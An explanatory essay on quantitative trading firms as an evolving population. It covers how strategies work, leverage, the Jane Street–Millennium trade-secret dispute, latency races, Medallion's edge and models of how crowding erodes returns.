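# Quantitative trading firms as a case of fast imitation and selection among organizations

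## What quantitative trading firms do and how a population of firms can evolve

Quantitative trading is buying and selling stocks, bonds, currencies and other assets by rules that a computer applies to data. People write the rules and decide how much money to trade with them. The computer calculates what to hold and sends the orders, often for thousands of securities at once. Hedge funds, banks and privately owned trading companies do this and compete to profit from the same small discrepancies in prices.

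That competition has interested physicists and biologists as well as economists. A profitable trading rule may be only a few pages of code, so a rival who learns it can adopt it far faster than it could copy a factory or a sales force, and each day's prices show whether the rule made or lost money. Researchers can therefore watch imitation and competition reshape a population of trading firms within years. Whether this counts as evolution depends on the details of how the business works.

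### One strategy, from data to profit

A strategy is a rule that turns data into trades. In *Market force, ecology, and evolution*, the physicist J. Doyne Farmer treats it as a mathematical function that takes past prices and any other information as input and returns the number of shares to hold next. Farmer wrote the paper while working at Prediction Company, a trading firm whose computers made every investment decision without human intervention.

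Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a strategy simple enough to follow by hand. It buys yesterday's losing stocks and sells short yesterday's winners. (To sell short is to borrow shares, sell them, and buy them back later, which pays if the price falls in between.) The data are yesterday's returns on *N* stocks, and the signal is the gap between each stock's return and the average. The portfolio gives stock *i* the weight

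$$w_i = -\frac{1}{N}\,(R_i - R_m)$$

where *R<sub>i</sub>* is the stock's return yesterday and *R<sub>m</sub>* the average return of all *N*. The minus sign makes the rule contrarian: the further a stock rose above the average, the more of it the fund sells short. Suppose there are four stocks, their average return yesterday was +1%, and the fund scales its weights up until it holds $100 million on each side.

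| Stock | Return yesterday | Gap to average | Position | Return today | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4% | +3 points | short $75 million | −2% | $1.5 million |
| B | +2% | +1 point | short $25 million | −2% | $0.5 million |
| C | 0% | −1 point | long $25 million | 0% | 0 |
| D | −2% | −3 points | long $75 million | 0% | 0 |

The fund made $2 million today even though the average stock fell by 1%. A portfolio like this is market-neutral, meaning it holds equal amounts of bought and short-sold stock, so general market moves roughly cancel. If all four stocks had fallen by 1%, the fund would have broken even.

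To move from one day's holdings to the next, the computer subtracts the old position from the new one and sends the difference to the market as orders. A market order trades at once at the best price on offer, while a limit order waits for a stated price and may never trade. Large orders move the price against the trader, up for a buyer and down for a seller. This price impact reduces profit and sets the strategy's capacity, which is the capital it can hold before price impact uses up its gains. Four stocks are easy to manage, but in 2006 the simulated rule covered 3,764 on average and rebalanced them every day, which is why firms that trade this way rely on software.

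Khandani and Lo point to two sources of profit for this rule. First, investors overreact, so part of yesterday's move tends to reverse. Second, buying yesterday's losers serves people who want to sell quickly and will accept a slightly worse price to do so. Market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell at quoted prices, earn their living from the same service. The rule loses money when prices keep moving the same way, for instance because a large holder has not finished selling.

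Other strategies use slower signals. Many sort stocks by factors, which are measurable traits, such as cheapness or recent gains, that help predict returns. Part of a factor's return compensates investors for bearing a known risk. Investors prize alpha, the return beyond what a strategy's exposure to known risks would earn. If those exposures would have earned 4% over a year and the portfolio made 7%, its alpha was 3%. Alpha decay is the fall in alpha over time, whatever the cause.

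The rate of return on the $2 million profit depends on how much capital the investor put up. Leverage is the total of long and short positions divided by the investor's own capital. Under the American margin rule known as Regulation T, a fund needs at least $100 million to support the $200 million of positions in the example. With that minimum, its leverage is 2 to 1 and its return for the day is 2%. Broker-dealers, which are licensed to trade securities for customers and for themselves, follow different rules. Khandani and Lo note that $25 million can be enough for them under certain conditions, which makes the leverage 8 to 1 and a $2 million profit or loss equal to 8% of capital.

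Because leverage multiplies both gains and losses, investors compare strategies by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. A fund that averages 10% a year when safe government bills pay 4%, with a standard deviation of 6%, has a Sharpe ratio of 1. Investors annualize a ratio calculated from daily returns by multiplying it by the square root of 250, the approximate number of trading days in a year. The contrarian rule averaged 0.15% a day in 2006 with a standard deviation of 0.52%, for an annual Sharpe ratio of about 4.5. That figure is too high because the simulation excludes trading costs and sets the risk-free rate at zero.

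### Who trades, and with whose money

A hedge fund pools money from outside investors and charges them for managing it. The average charge in the second quarter of 2026 was 1.32% of assets a year plus 15.74% of profits, according to *Hedge Fund Launches Fell to an Estimated 100 in the Second Quarter* (2026). A proprietary trading firm trades its owners' money and keeps all the profit, and a bank's proprietary desk does the same with the bank's money. High-frequency firms, many of them proprietary, hold positions for seconds or less and earn a little on each of a very large number of trades, often as market makers. These categories overlap. Statistical arbitrage funds make short-term bets on reversals across hundreds or thousands of stocks, holding positions for anywhere from seconds to days. Khandani and Lo observed that by 2007 some of these funds were adding slower strategies so they could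 manage more capital, while many slower funds were adding fast ones.

Hedge funds, including those that aren't quantitative, managed a record $5.64 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund assets edge to record $5.64tn* (2026). Most hedge fund capital comes from pension funds, university endowments and sovereign wealth funds, the news site CryptoRank reported, citing the industry data company HFR. These investors can withdraw their money, but usually only on fixed dates and after a notice period, and some contracts lock up new money for a year or more. A firm that trades only its owners' capital has no outside investors who could withdraw money after a bad quarter.

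Lenders can act much faster. A prime broker is a bank, or a division of one, that lends a fund cash and shares and holds the fund's positions as security. A few banks dominate the business, and HFR's *Hedge Fund Launches, Liquidations Rise to Begin Volatile 2026* (2026) lists Goldman Sachs, UBS, JP Morgan and Morgan Stanley as the largest. When positions lose value, the broker can issue a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral, and a fund that cannot meet the call must close positions.

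If the fund with $25 million of capital and $200 million of positions loses $5 million, its capital falls to $20 million and its leverage rises to about 10 to 1. If its lender insists on 8 to 1, the fund has to cut its positions to $160 million. A loss of 2.5% on the positions has then forced it to close almost a fifth of them, and the closing trades have a price impact of their own. Traders call the rapid closing of a portfolio an unwind. An unwind hurts other firms when there is crowding, which means that so much capital is in similar positions that holders lower one another's returns or suffer from one another's selling. Khandani and Lo suspect that such an unwind caused the losses at quantitative funds in August 2007.

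Real funds sit between the two leverage ratios in the example, at least on average. Goldman Sachs put its hedge fund clients' gross leverage at about 294% in June 2025, or 2.9 to 1, according to Hedgeweek's *hedge fund leverage hits five year high as managers pile into financials*. The Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector*, from May 2026, uses a wider measure that includes derivatives, and shows leverage near its record and higher among the larger funds. It also warns of spillovers if a leveraged fund suddenly loses its funding. However, Walker (2026), in *Hedge fund portfolio liquidity hits record $13.8 trillion*, reported that the share of hedge fund assets that managers could sell within a day has reached an all-time high, even while short-term borrowing rose. This is only partly reassuring, because the amount one fund can sell on a quiet day is a poor guide to how much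 many funds can sell at once.

### What selection needs, and what it acts on

A population evolves by selection if its members vary, if they pass on their differences, and if some of those differences help members grow or survive. Selection is a change in the population's make-up that happens because some variants grow or survive more than others. Without inheritance, successful members leave no copies that resemble them, so improvements don't accumulate. Copying fidelity is how closely a copy matches the original in whatever makes the original succeed.

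Farmer and Geanakoplos (2008), in *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics*, find inheritance, variation and selection in finance. Traders carry strategies with them when they change jobs and start new firms, which provides inheritance, and they modify old strategies into new ones, which provides variation. Profitable strategies spread and unprofitable ones vanish, although Farmer and Geanakoplos add that marketing and psychological appeal also affect which ones spread. Both knew the business first-hand from developing strategies for hedge funds, but they knew of only two papers with data on which strategies traders really use, and each counted just two broad types.

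In this picture a strategy corresponds to a biological species, and its abundance is an amount of money. *Frontiers of finance* takes the population of a strategy to be the total capital of everyone who follows it, so ten firms with $10 million each in the contrarian rule count the same as one firm with $100 million. Farmer's model changes that population by a simple bookkeeping rule:

$$c_{t+1} = c_t + a\,g_t + \gamma$$

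Here *c* is the capital in the strategy, *g* its profit, *a* the rate at which its owners reinvest profit, and *γ* any money from outside. If two strategies start with $100 million each and reinvest everything, and one earns 10% a year while the other loses 5%, they hold about $161 million and $77 million after five years. The better one's share of their combined capital rises from half to about two thirds, even though no firm has opened or closed and nobody has copied anything.

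Outside money can have the opposite effect. *Hedge Funds Drew $36 Billion of Net Inflows in the Third Quarter* (2026) reports that investors put $15.4 billion into multi-strategy funds in the third quarter of 2026, more than into any other type, although those funds had just lost 1.4%. One quarter is little evidence of how investors choose over the long run, but it shows that *γ* need not follow *g*.

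A strategy's returns also depend on how much capital already follows it and other strategies, which ecologists call density dependence. Farmer and Geanakoplos measure this by how the return on strategy *i* changes when a little more capital enters strategy *j*. If extra capital in either one lowers the other's return, the two compete. If extra capital in *j* raises *i*'s return while extra capital in *i* lowers *j*'s, *i* preys on *j*. If extra capital in each raises the other's return, they are partners.

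Firms make up a second population, which can change independently of the population of strategies. A firm can grow, close, or give rise to new firms when its employees leave to start their own. If it drops a failing strategy and survives, selection has acted on the strategy but not on the firm. A firm can also close because its lenders panicked, while its former traders run the same strategy elsewhere the following year. For firms to evolve in their own right, new firms would have to inherit whatever made their parent firms good at the business (how they hire, test ideas, and control risk), which is harder to pass on than a formula.

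Farmer lists several gaps in the analogy with biology. Nothing in nature resembles a price that every participant sees almost at once. Any two strategies can be combined, whereas different species mostly cannot interbreed. People also invent strategies deliberately to solve particular problems, so new variants should appear much faster than they would through random mutation. None of these gaps removes variation, inheritance or differential success.

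Copying, entry and feedback are all faster in trading than in most industries. A firm that knows a trading rule can run it as soon as its programmers have written and tested the code. It can enter a new line of trading with its existing staff and computers, and it gets about 250 daily results a year. Trading is therefore a good place to examine the claim that ordinary companies copy one another too badly to evolve, and to ask what might change if AI systems staffed the companies. However, hedge funds do not open and close unusually fast. HFR counted 561 launches and 287 closures in 2025, about 7% and 3% of the 8,464 active funds reported in Sharecafe's *Hedge Fund Capital Reaches Record High*. Daily results are also noisy. At a Sharpe ratio of 1, it takes about four years for the average return to be two standard errors above the risk-free rate, a common minimum for treating a return as more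 than luck. Nor does fast copying guarantee a fast-changing market. In the three-strategy model of *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (2020), with realistic parameters, the shift of capital between strategies removed pricing errors only very slowly.

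## How trading strategies spread between firms and what keeps them secret

A rival can copy a trading rule of a few pages exactly and still lose money. To profit from it, the rival also needs the data the rule uses, a way to trade at similar prices, credit on similar terms, and enough confidence in the rule to keep following it through a bad month. The difficulty of copying a strategy therefore depends on how many of these the rival obtains with the rule.

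### What outsiders can read

Academic papers are the most complete public source of trading strategies. The contrarian rule that Khandani and Lo simulated in 2007 had been in print since 1990, and anyone with a table of daily returns can reproduce it from one line of algebra. *AlphaX* (de Castro, 2025) describes a slower strategy for the Brazilian market. A program scores companies on profitability, solvency, valuation and growth, estimates what each share is worth, and buys up to four that look most underpriced. It sells a share when the price reaches the estimate, when the price falls by a fixed amount, or at the end of the quarter. The paper also lists the program's simulated purchases for each quarter, so readers can check a copy of the strategy against the original.

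However, readers who copy a published strategy don't get the prices used to test it. De Castro's simulation assumes that every trade takes place at the average of the day's high and low, but a follower pays whatever sellers ask, and pays more if other readers send the same order. Copying a strategy exactly also doesn't help if the original profit was luck. A researcher who tries hundreds of rules on the same historical data will find some that fit it by chance, and de Castro notes that strategies often do worse in live markets than in simulation. Even sound rules tend to earn less after publication. Published rules are also a selected group, because a researcher who finds a rule worth hundreds of millions of dollars has good reason to keep it secret.

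Some authors publish signals in bulk. Alpha101 is a public collection of 101 short formulas written as computer code, so a copy can be exact. Tang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAgent*, use it to measure whether a new formula is original. They draw each formula as a tree, with operations such as averages at the branching points and data such as trading volume at the tips. The similarity *s* of two formulas is the number of nodes in the largest piece that their trees share. A new formula *f* then gets the score

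$$S(f) = \max_{\phi \in Z} s(f, \phi)$$

which is its largest overlap with any formula *φ* in the collection *Z*. Suppose a library formula divides today's volume by its average over 20 days, and a new one multiplies that ratio by yesterday's return. The shared piece is the whole of the old formula.

This detects copied text better than copied trades. Ranking stocks by earnings divided by price and ranking them by price divided by earnings produce different trees, but for profitable companies one list is simply the reverse of the other. A library of formulas also leaves out which ones to combine, how much money to put behind each, and when to drop one. Having the file gives a firm no advantage, since every competitor can download it too.

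Holdings reports reveal more about slow strategies than fast ones. American rules require large investment managers to list their US stocks every quarter, up to 45 days after the quarter ends. The list can be a fair copy of a portfolio that changes slowly, but it omits short positions and any stock bought and sold within the quarter. The contrarian rule changes its portfolio every day, so a filing would show only the long half of one of the quarter's about sixty portfolios, weeks after the rule had replaced it.

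### Jane Street's lawsuit against Millennium

People who change firms take with them knowledge that public documents leave out, such as which ideas failed, how to read an ambiguous signal, and how much to trade on it. Jane Street's *Amended Complaint* (2024) describes an alleged transfer of this kind in unusual detail, though it is one side's account and the firm blacked out many passages.

In early 2024 two traders, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood, left Jane Street for Millennium Management. Jane Street is a proprietary trading firm that employed more than 2,600 people at the time, and Millennium is a hedge fund manager with more than $60 billion. Schadewald had come to Jane Street from the bank Barclays in 2018 and ran its desk for options on the S&P 500 stock index. (An option is the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price by a fixed date.) Spottiswood reported to him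 and ran the strategy in dispute day to day.

Jane Street said it began researching that strategy in 2018. Profits were modest until 2023, when the firm began placing trades to learn how the market would respond. The traders called these trades "expensive" but thought they were a good investment. The test trades convinced colleagues who had doubted the idea. The team grew from five people to about twenty-five, and profits multiplied in the second half of the year.

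The complaint lists three groups of secrets. The first is tested trading methods, including the signals, the rules of thumb for interpreting them, and the knowledge of how profitable they were. The second is the findings from the 2023 test trades. The third is the models that triggered trades during the day, along with their settings and the selection of their training data. The defendants replied that their trading at Millennium did not use sophisticated automated programs. Jane Street then argued that they were using the rules of thumb and the findings, which a person can remember. Schadewald's contract already defined confidential information to include whatever Schadewald remembered. So even by Jane Street's account, the defendants were using its ideas without most of its software.

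As evidence, Jane Street said profits from the strategy fell by more than half in March, the month after Schadewald left. It also said a newcomer had started placing similar orders through the same broker in mid-February. In March the broker twice stopped processing Jane Street's orders, which it had never done before, and explained that another client was active in the same trade.

The traders denied using any secrets. According to Bloomberg's *Ex-Jane Street Trader Pillories Claims He Stole Trade Secrets* (2024), Jane Street put its lost profits for February and March at more than $150 million, while Schadewald said the pair had made only about $4 million for Millennium by mid-April. He suggested that Jane Street's heavy risk-taking might explain its losses, and complained that the firm's description of its secret would cover any options trading in India.

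Both figures could be accurate. In a thin market, a second buyer bids up the price the first has to pay, and the first firm can lose more than the second earns. But a gap of nearly fortyfold is hard to explain that way. A one-month fall in profit is also weak evidence for any single cause, especially when two of the people who ran the strategy had just left. Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium* (2024) reports the defendants' later claim that Jane Street's India options team had record results in the months after the departures. That claim weakens Jane Street's case but doesn't settle it, because the Indian market was growing fast and a whole team's results don't show what one strategy earned.

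Judge Paul Engelmayer refused to bar the traders from using the disputed strategy during the case, reasoning that money could compensate Jane Street if it won. He also doubted at first that the firm had identified a protectable secret, and in May 2024 he gave it a deadline to specify one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street Ordered to Detail Secret India Trading Strategy* (2024). He later dismissed the defendants' counterclaims that Jane Street had sued in bad faith. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the parties settled in December 2024 on undisclosed terms. Both traders stayed at Millennium, and no court decided whether they had copied anything.

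India's securities regulator, SEBI, has since accused Jane Street of market manipulation. SEBI calculated that the firm gained about $4.3 billion from Indian markets between January 2023 and March 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The dispute was still before an appeals tribunal in October 2026, where SEBI argued that Jane Street should explain its trading rather than ask for more documents, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the trades SEBI objects to are the ones in the lawsuit. If they are, and SEBI is right, then part of what Jane Street was protecting was an ability to move prices, which depends on size as well as knowledge.

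### Working out a strategy from the market

It is hard for a rival to deduce a firm's trading rule from prices, though possible in principle. Exchanges publish trades without the traders' names, each price reflects everybody's orders at once, and many different rules would fit the same data. Jane Street claimed that a competitor could not identify or imitate its trading from market information. It had a legal motive to say so, since the law does not protect what others can easily find out, but the claim is plausible for a strategy that relied on costly experiments.

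It is much easier to detect that a firm is making money than to work out its trading rule. Jane Street inferred that it had a competitor from its own falling profits and from a broker that handled both firms' orders. While still at the firm, Schadewald had proposed removing the strategy's profits from internal records because their size might attract attention. At the April hearing, Jane Street's lawyer worried that naming the country alone would prompt others to try to work out the details. The defendants' lawyers then accidentally revealed that it was India, and the strategy's $1 billion profit in 2023 also became public. After that, any firm with an options desk knew roughly where to look. Such a hint doesn't reveal the rule, but it saves a rival years of searching in the wrong places.

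### Finding the same pattern independently

Firms can end up with the same trades without learning anything from each other, because they buy price histories and company accounts from the same suppliers, hire graduates of the same university departments, and test their ideas in similar ways. Two researchers who rank American stocks by their gains over the past year will produce nearly the same list. Tang and colleagues see the same pattern in language models, which tend to produce versions of well-known factors when left to invent trading signals.

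Commercial risk models are another common reason firms trade alike. These models, sold by several suppliers, estimate how strongly each stock responds to influences such as its industry, size or recent gains. A fund feeds the estimates into an optimizer, a program that looks for the portfolio with the highest expected return at an acceptable risk. If a supplier raises its risk estimate for a stock, the optimizers at many client funds will tend to reduce their holdings of it at about the same time, even if the funds have quite different forecasts and don't know what the others hold.

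The Jane Street case depended on this distinction. The defendants called the strategy textbook material that experienced traders could develop for themselves. Jane Street replied that, if so, other traders at Millennium would already have been using it. It quoted a text message in which Schadewald, before joining Millennium, allegedly said of the traders there that "they all do the same dumb strategies." If genuine, the message describes traders with matching positions but doesn't show whether copying led them there.

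Timing and detail help to distinguish copying from independent discovery. A copy appears after some contact between firms, such as a hire, and may reproduce arbitrary choices, like an averaging period of 17 days where 15 or 20 would do. Independent discoveries tend to follow a new dataset or a newly opened market, and they differ in their details. Biologists call this second pattern convergent evolution, the process that gave both sharks and dolphins their fins. Both copying and independent discovery lower returns by bringing more capital into similar positions, but secrecy can protect a firm only against copying.

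### Contracts and courts

Most firms start by limiting who knows what. Renaissance Technologies uses thirty-page nondisclosure agreements that bind even retired employees, according to Gregory Zuckerman's history of the trading firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market*, which De Castro cites. Jane Street restricts access to its data and code, and Spottiswood's contract prohibited him from discussing confidential matters outside the office, even with colleagues. Spottiswood also advised against putting interns on the disputed strategy.

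A non-compete contract keeps a former employee out of the industry for a time. Citadel's often last two years, even for junior staff, while Jane Street usually has none, according to Butcher (2026) in *Citadel's new California quant trading business and the non-compete question*. Some last longer. A former president of Weiss Asset Management signed a three-year non-compete and a five-year trading restriction straight out of college, and sued in 2026 when the company tried to block a move to Millennium (Law360, *Asset Management Exec Sues To Void 2008 Noncompete*).

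Non-competes are useful because strategies lose value while a trader waits to start the next job. If a strategy's alpha halves every year, a trader who sits out two years can take only a quarter of it to a new firm. General research methods age more slowly, so non-competes protect signals better than skills. They also make it harder to hire. California law voids them, even for people who signed elsewhere, but Citadel has opened a unit there under Alexey Poyarkov, a recruit from a local quantitative firm. Butcher infers that Citadel wanted Poyarkov enough to give up the protection. Anyone who leaves the new team will be able to join a competitor the next day and use what they have learned, subject only to confidentiality rules.

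Those rules depend on trade-secret law. To win a case in the United States, a firm must show that the information has economic value because others don't know it, and that the firm took reasonable steps to keep it secret. A trading strategy can qualify, but it is hard to separate from the general skill that employees may take anywhere. Under Schadewald's contract, general skills and public knowledge were not confidential, but a combination of public facts could be. Most useful trading ideas are combinations of public facts, so the outcome of a case depends heavily on what the judge counts as a secret.

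Firms can take limited encouragement from recent cases. Citadel Securities, a market maker, sued former employees who founded the cryptocurrency trading firm Portofino Technologies. It later dropped the trade-secret suit, although it won a $6 million judgment in the dispute, according to Law360's *Portofino Says Citadel Used Dismissal To Fuel Press Campaign*. Criminal prosecution is rarer and more frightening. Bloomberg Law's *Quant Firm’s $1 Billion Code Is Focus of Rare Criminal Case* (2025) describes the charges against Richard Ho, formerly of Headlands Technologies, a quantitative firm that spent more than $1 billion developing the building blocks of its code. Ho pleaded not guilty and faces up to ten years in prison.

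Part of Ho's defence concerns how similar code must be to count as a copy. Prosecutors had seized 15 terabytes of files from Ho's new firm, but Ho's lawyer told a hearing in September 2025 that Ho had written the source code and that the government had only 61 snippets (Lee 2026, in *Extra*). The case went to a jury trial in New York, where the defence denied that Ho had used any secret recipe at the new firm, according to Law360's *Quant Trader Denies Using Stolen Recipe At Code Theft Trial*.

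Courts are also slow for a business that sees its results daily. The dispute between Jane Street and Millennium lasted about eight months, and the traders could keep trading in India throughout. By suing, Jane Street lost some of the secrecy it was trying to defend. The law probably protects secrets more through deterrence than through lawsuits, by discouraging employees from copying files and making employers wary of hiring them.

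### When everyone knows the rule

Other barriers to copying remain even when the formula is common knowledge. Data can be private because a firm paid for exclusive access or generated the data itself, as Jane Street did with its test trades. Execution systems reduce price impact by splitting large orders and choosing when and where to send them. A copier whose lender allows less leverage also earns less on its capital from the same trades.

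Speed is the best-measured barrier to imitation. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) studies latency arbitrage, in which firms race to trade at prices that are a fraction of a second out of date. When the price of S&P 500 futures jumps in Chicago, standing offers to sell related assets elsewhere become too cheap. Fast firms try to buy, and the dealers who made the offers try to cancel them. They all see the same price change and know how to respond, so the outcome depends on speed rather than a secret strategy.

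The study used the messages passing between traders and the London Stock Exchange, which, unlike ordinary market data, also include failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. Britain's financial regulator obtained about 2.2 billion of these messages, covering the 350 largest listed British companies over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015. Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same stock, price and side at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The attempts could all be trades, or a mixture of trades and cancellations.

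The average stock among the largest 100 had 537 races a day, about one a minute, and races made up around 22% of trading volume. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth about £2, or roughly £1,100 a day for one large stock. The winner lost money in about a fifth of races, judged by the price one second later. The researchers estimated that races were worth £60 million a year in Britain and about $5 billion across the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion under other assumptions. The global figure is less certain than the London counts because it is extrapolated from nine weeks on one exchange.

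| Firms | Share of race wins | Share of race losses |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | about 55% | about 66% |
| Top 6 | 82% | 87% |

The leading firms account for most of the lost races as well as most of the wins, because they are mostly racing one another. The gaps between them are small, and in about 4% of races the exchange processed the message that arrived second before the one that arrived first. They are far ahead of all other firms, and a serious competitor needs microwave links between cities, specialized hardware, space beside the exchange's computers, and engineers who can make it all work. A newcomer can learn the rule from a public paper but will earn very little from it without that equipment.

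This barrier exists partly because exchanges process orders one at a time in order of arrival, so a firm that is even slightly faster takes the whole profit. Aquilina and colleagues argue that collecting orders and matching them in frequent batches would eliminate the races and cut the cost of trading by 17%. It would also make much of the fast firms' equipment worthless, which suggests that a firm's lasting advantage can depend as much on the market's rules as on the firm itself.

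### How Medallion has stayed ahead

Renaissance Technologies runs the Medallion fund for its own staff. Zuckerman puts the fund's average annual return from 1988 to 2018 at 66% before fees and 39% after. A single secret formula is unlikely to explain three decades of such returns, since formulas leak and others rediscover them.

A remark by Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, points to a different explanation. Mercer said that the firm is right 50.75% of the time, in a passage of Zuckerman's book that Aquilina and colleagues quote. Suppose a firm makes *N* independent bets of equal size, each with probability *p* of winning a fixed amount and otherwise losing the same amount. Its expected gain divided by the standard deviation of that gain is

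$$\frac{(2p-1)\sqrt{N}}{2\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

With *p* at 0.5075, the ratio is about 0.015 times the square root of *N*. After 100 bets it is 0.15, and the firm has roughly a 56% chance of being ahead. After 10,000 bets it is 1.5, and the chance is about 93%. Real bets overlap, so making more of them helps less than this, and Mercer was speaking loosely. Still, the arithmetic shows how a firm that can find thousands of bets can turn a tiny edge into reliable income.

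It also explains why copying such a firm would be hard. If each bet wins or loses 1% of the amount at stake, the average gain is 0.015%. A competitor that had every formula but paid 0.02 percentage points more per trade would lose money. One that stole a single signal would need a long time to distinguish its edge from luck. To match the firm, a competitor would need most of the signals, the system that combines them, the cheap execution, and the staff who replace signals as they fade.

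Renaissance has also kept Medallion small, at around $10 billion, by paying out profits instead of letting them accumulate. That limits price impact, and having no outside investors means fewer people to inform and no one to withdraw money in a panic. Three decades of such returns rule out luck as the main explanation, but outsiders can't establish how much each of these choices contributed, partly because the firm is so secretive. Other firms with lengthy contracts and thousands of signals may also have failed without being written about.

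### Copying inside a firm

Most of these obstacles disappear within a single firm. A second trading desk can run the same code on the same data through the same brokers, borrow on the same terms, and ask the code's author when something breaks. AI tools have reduced the remaining effort. Cubist, the quantitative arm of the hedge fund manager Point72, accuses a former research lead, Xin Jin, of using the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex to extract and combine colleagues' work for use at a competitor. *The cautionary tale of the hedge fund quant and the $30m* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Cubist counts 4,117 queries. Jin denies taking anything, and says that AI agents wrote many of the queries and that his job required him to understand every model the team used. On either account, one employee with ordinary access could query an AI tool about an entire team's research.

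Firms often deliberately limit how widely a strategy spreads among their own staff. Millennium divides its traders into "pods", semi-independent teams that do not share strategies with one another. Jane Street alleged that this arrangement lets Millennium profit from other firms' secrets while keeping them from spreading within the company. A less sinister reason is that a strategy is less likely to reach competitors when fewer people know it. Even Jane Street, which prides itself on its collaborative culture, kept the Indian strategy from many of its own staff.

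Copying is therefore very easy inside a firm that permits it. Firms can also easily copy published rules, but so can their competitors. Strategies that still make good money are often difficult and expensive to copy from another firm. The usual way is to hire somebody who knows the strategy, which can involve a large pay package, a wait of two years or more, and a lawsuit. Even then, the recruit may bring the ideas but not the code, data or colleagues that made them profitable.

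## Why a strategy earns less as more firms use it

When a rival copies a strategy, both firms want to buy the same stocks at about the same time, and each one's buying raises the price for the other. The firm that had the strategy first can no longer trade at its old prices, even though it still has the same code, data and staff.

### From price impact to falling returns

Suppose a rule finds a basket of stocks that costs $100 today and will be worth $110 in a year, while similar stocks gain nothing. Each $1 billion that follows the rule raises the price its followers pay by $1. With $1 billion in the strategy, they buy at $101 and gain $9. With $4 billion, they buy at $104 and gain $6. To a good approximation, the yearly return on capital is a straight line:

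$$r = a - bK$$

*K* is the total capital of everyone who follows the rule, *a* is 10%, and *b* is 1 percentage point per $1 billion. Data, staff and borrowing cost another *c* = 2% of capital a year. These numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

Total profit is *K*(*a* − *c* − *bK*). An extra $1 billion earns the going return but lowers the return on all the money already invested. A single owner with $3 billion in the strategy makes 5% after costs, or $150 million. With $4 billion the owner makes 4%, or $160 million, and with $5 billion the owner makes 3%, or $150 million. The owner would therefore stop at $4 billion, even though a larger investment would still make money. Renaissance's practice of paying out Medallion's profits instead of reinvesting them is consistent with this reasoning.

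Four firms that share the strategy could hold $1 billion each and split the $160 million. If one of them adds $100 million, the return after costs falls from 4% to 3.9% for everyone. That firm's profit rises from $40 million to $42.9 million, while its three rivals lose $3 million between them. The group's total profit falls by $0.1 million, but each firm has a reason to expand because it would gain $2.9 million by doing so. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) describes the general problem, which is that each investor allows for the crowding cost to its own position, whereas a planner would count the cost to all of them.

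Expansion stops when no firm can gain by changing its size alone. If firm *i* holds *q<sub>i</sub>* and its rivals hold *Q* in total, its profit is *q<sub>i</sub>*(*a* − *c* − *bq<sub>i</sub>* − *bQ*). Setting the derivative with respect to *q<sub>i</sub>* to zero, and then giving all *N* firms the same size, yields

$$q = \frac{a-c}{b(N+1)}, \qquad \text{return after costs} = \frac{a-c}{N+1}, \qquad \text{profit per firm} = \frac{(a-c)^2}{b(N+1)^2}$$

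Economists call this Cournot competition, after the French mathematician who worked it out in 1838 for rival sellers of spring water. Lee (2025) applies it to trading in *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting*. The derivative has to be taken before the firms are made equal. An earlier version of the paper reversed these steps, which amounts to assuming that all the firms expand together, so it arrived at the size a cartel would choose.

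| Equal firms | Total capital | Return after costs | Profit per firm | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 billion | 4% | $160 million | $160 million |
| 2 | $5.3 billion | 2.7% | $71 million | $142 million |
| 4 | $6.4 billion | 1.6% | $26 million | $102 million |
| 9 | $7.2 billion | 0.8% | $6.4 million | $58 million |
| No limit | $8 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first rival reduces the original owner's profit more than any later one. The owner loses $89 million and the rival earns $71 million, or 80 cents for each dollar the owner loses. For the model to produce the nearly fortyfold gap in the Jane Street case, the copier would have to trade far more than was in its own interest.

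*Closed-Loop Nash Competition for Liquidity* (2021) models several traders who exploit the same signal and whose trades all move the same price. They trade more than is good for them as a group, but they overtrade a little less when each can respond to the others along the way than when all fix their plans in advance. Real trading firms probably get little of this benefit because they are so secretive.

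The straight line is also a simplification, because a large order twice the size usually has less than twice the price impact. If impact grew with the square root of capital instead, and the strategy still broke even at $8 billion, a single owner would stop adding capital at about $3.6 billion rather than $4 billion, but returns would still fall as more rivals entered.

### Where entry stops

If anyone can enter at no cost beyond the 2%, firms keep entering until the strategy holds $8 billion, its capacity, and excess profit is zero. The strategy still returns 2% before costs, so a researcher with past prices would find a rule that appears to beat the market and might wonder why nobody exploits it. A firm with running costs of 1% would still make money.

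Entry usually also has a fixed cost, such as a dataset or a team of programmers. Lee shows that a fixed cost stops entry at a finite number of firms. In the constructed example, each of *N* firms earns $640 million divided by (*N* + 1)². If taking part costs $8 million a year, seven firms can survive on $10 million each, but an eighth would reduce each firm's earnings to $7.9 million, which is less than the fixed cost. Making the strategy cheaper to copy lets more firms enter, so each earns less from it. If the fixed cost drops to $1 million, 24 firms can survive, and the return after running costs falls from 1% to about 0.3%.

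*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) gives the best-known argument that competition can't remove trading profits altogether. In its model, a trader can pay a fee to learn something about an asset's future return or rely on the price alone. The price reveals part of what the informed traders know, because they bid it up when they learn good news. Random changes in the asset's supply also move the price, and uninformed traders can't tell whether a price change came from supply or from informed trading.

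As more traders pay for research, each gains less from it, because others can learn more from the price and there are fewer uninformed traders for each informed one to profit from. Traders start or stop paying until the two choices are equally attractive. If prices revealed everything, anyone paying for research could stop and do just as well, so everyone would stop. Prices would then contain no information, and the first trader to resume research would make a profit. Prices must therefore stay inaccurate enough to repay the cost of research. Grossman and Stiglitz call this an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium."

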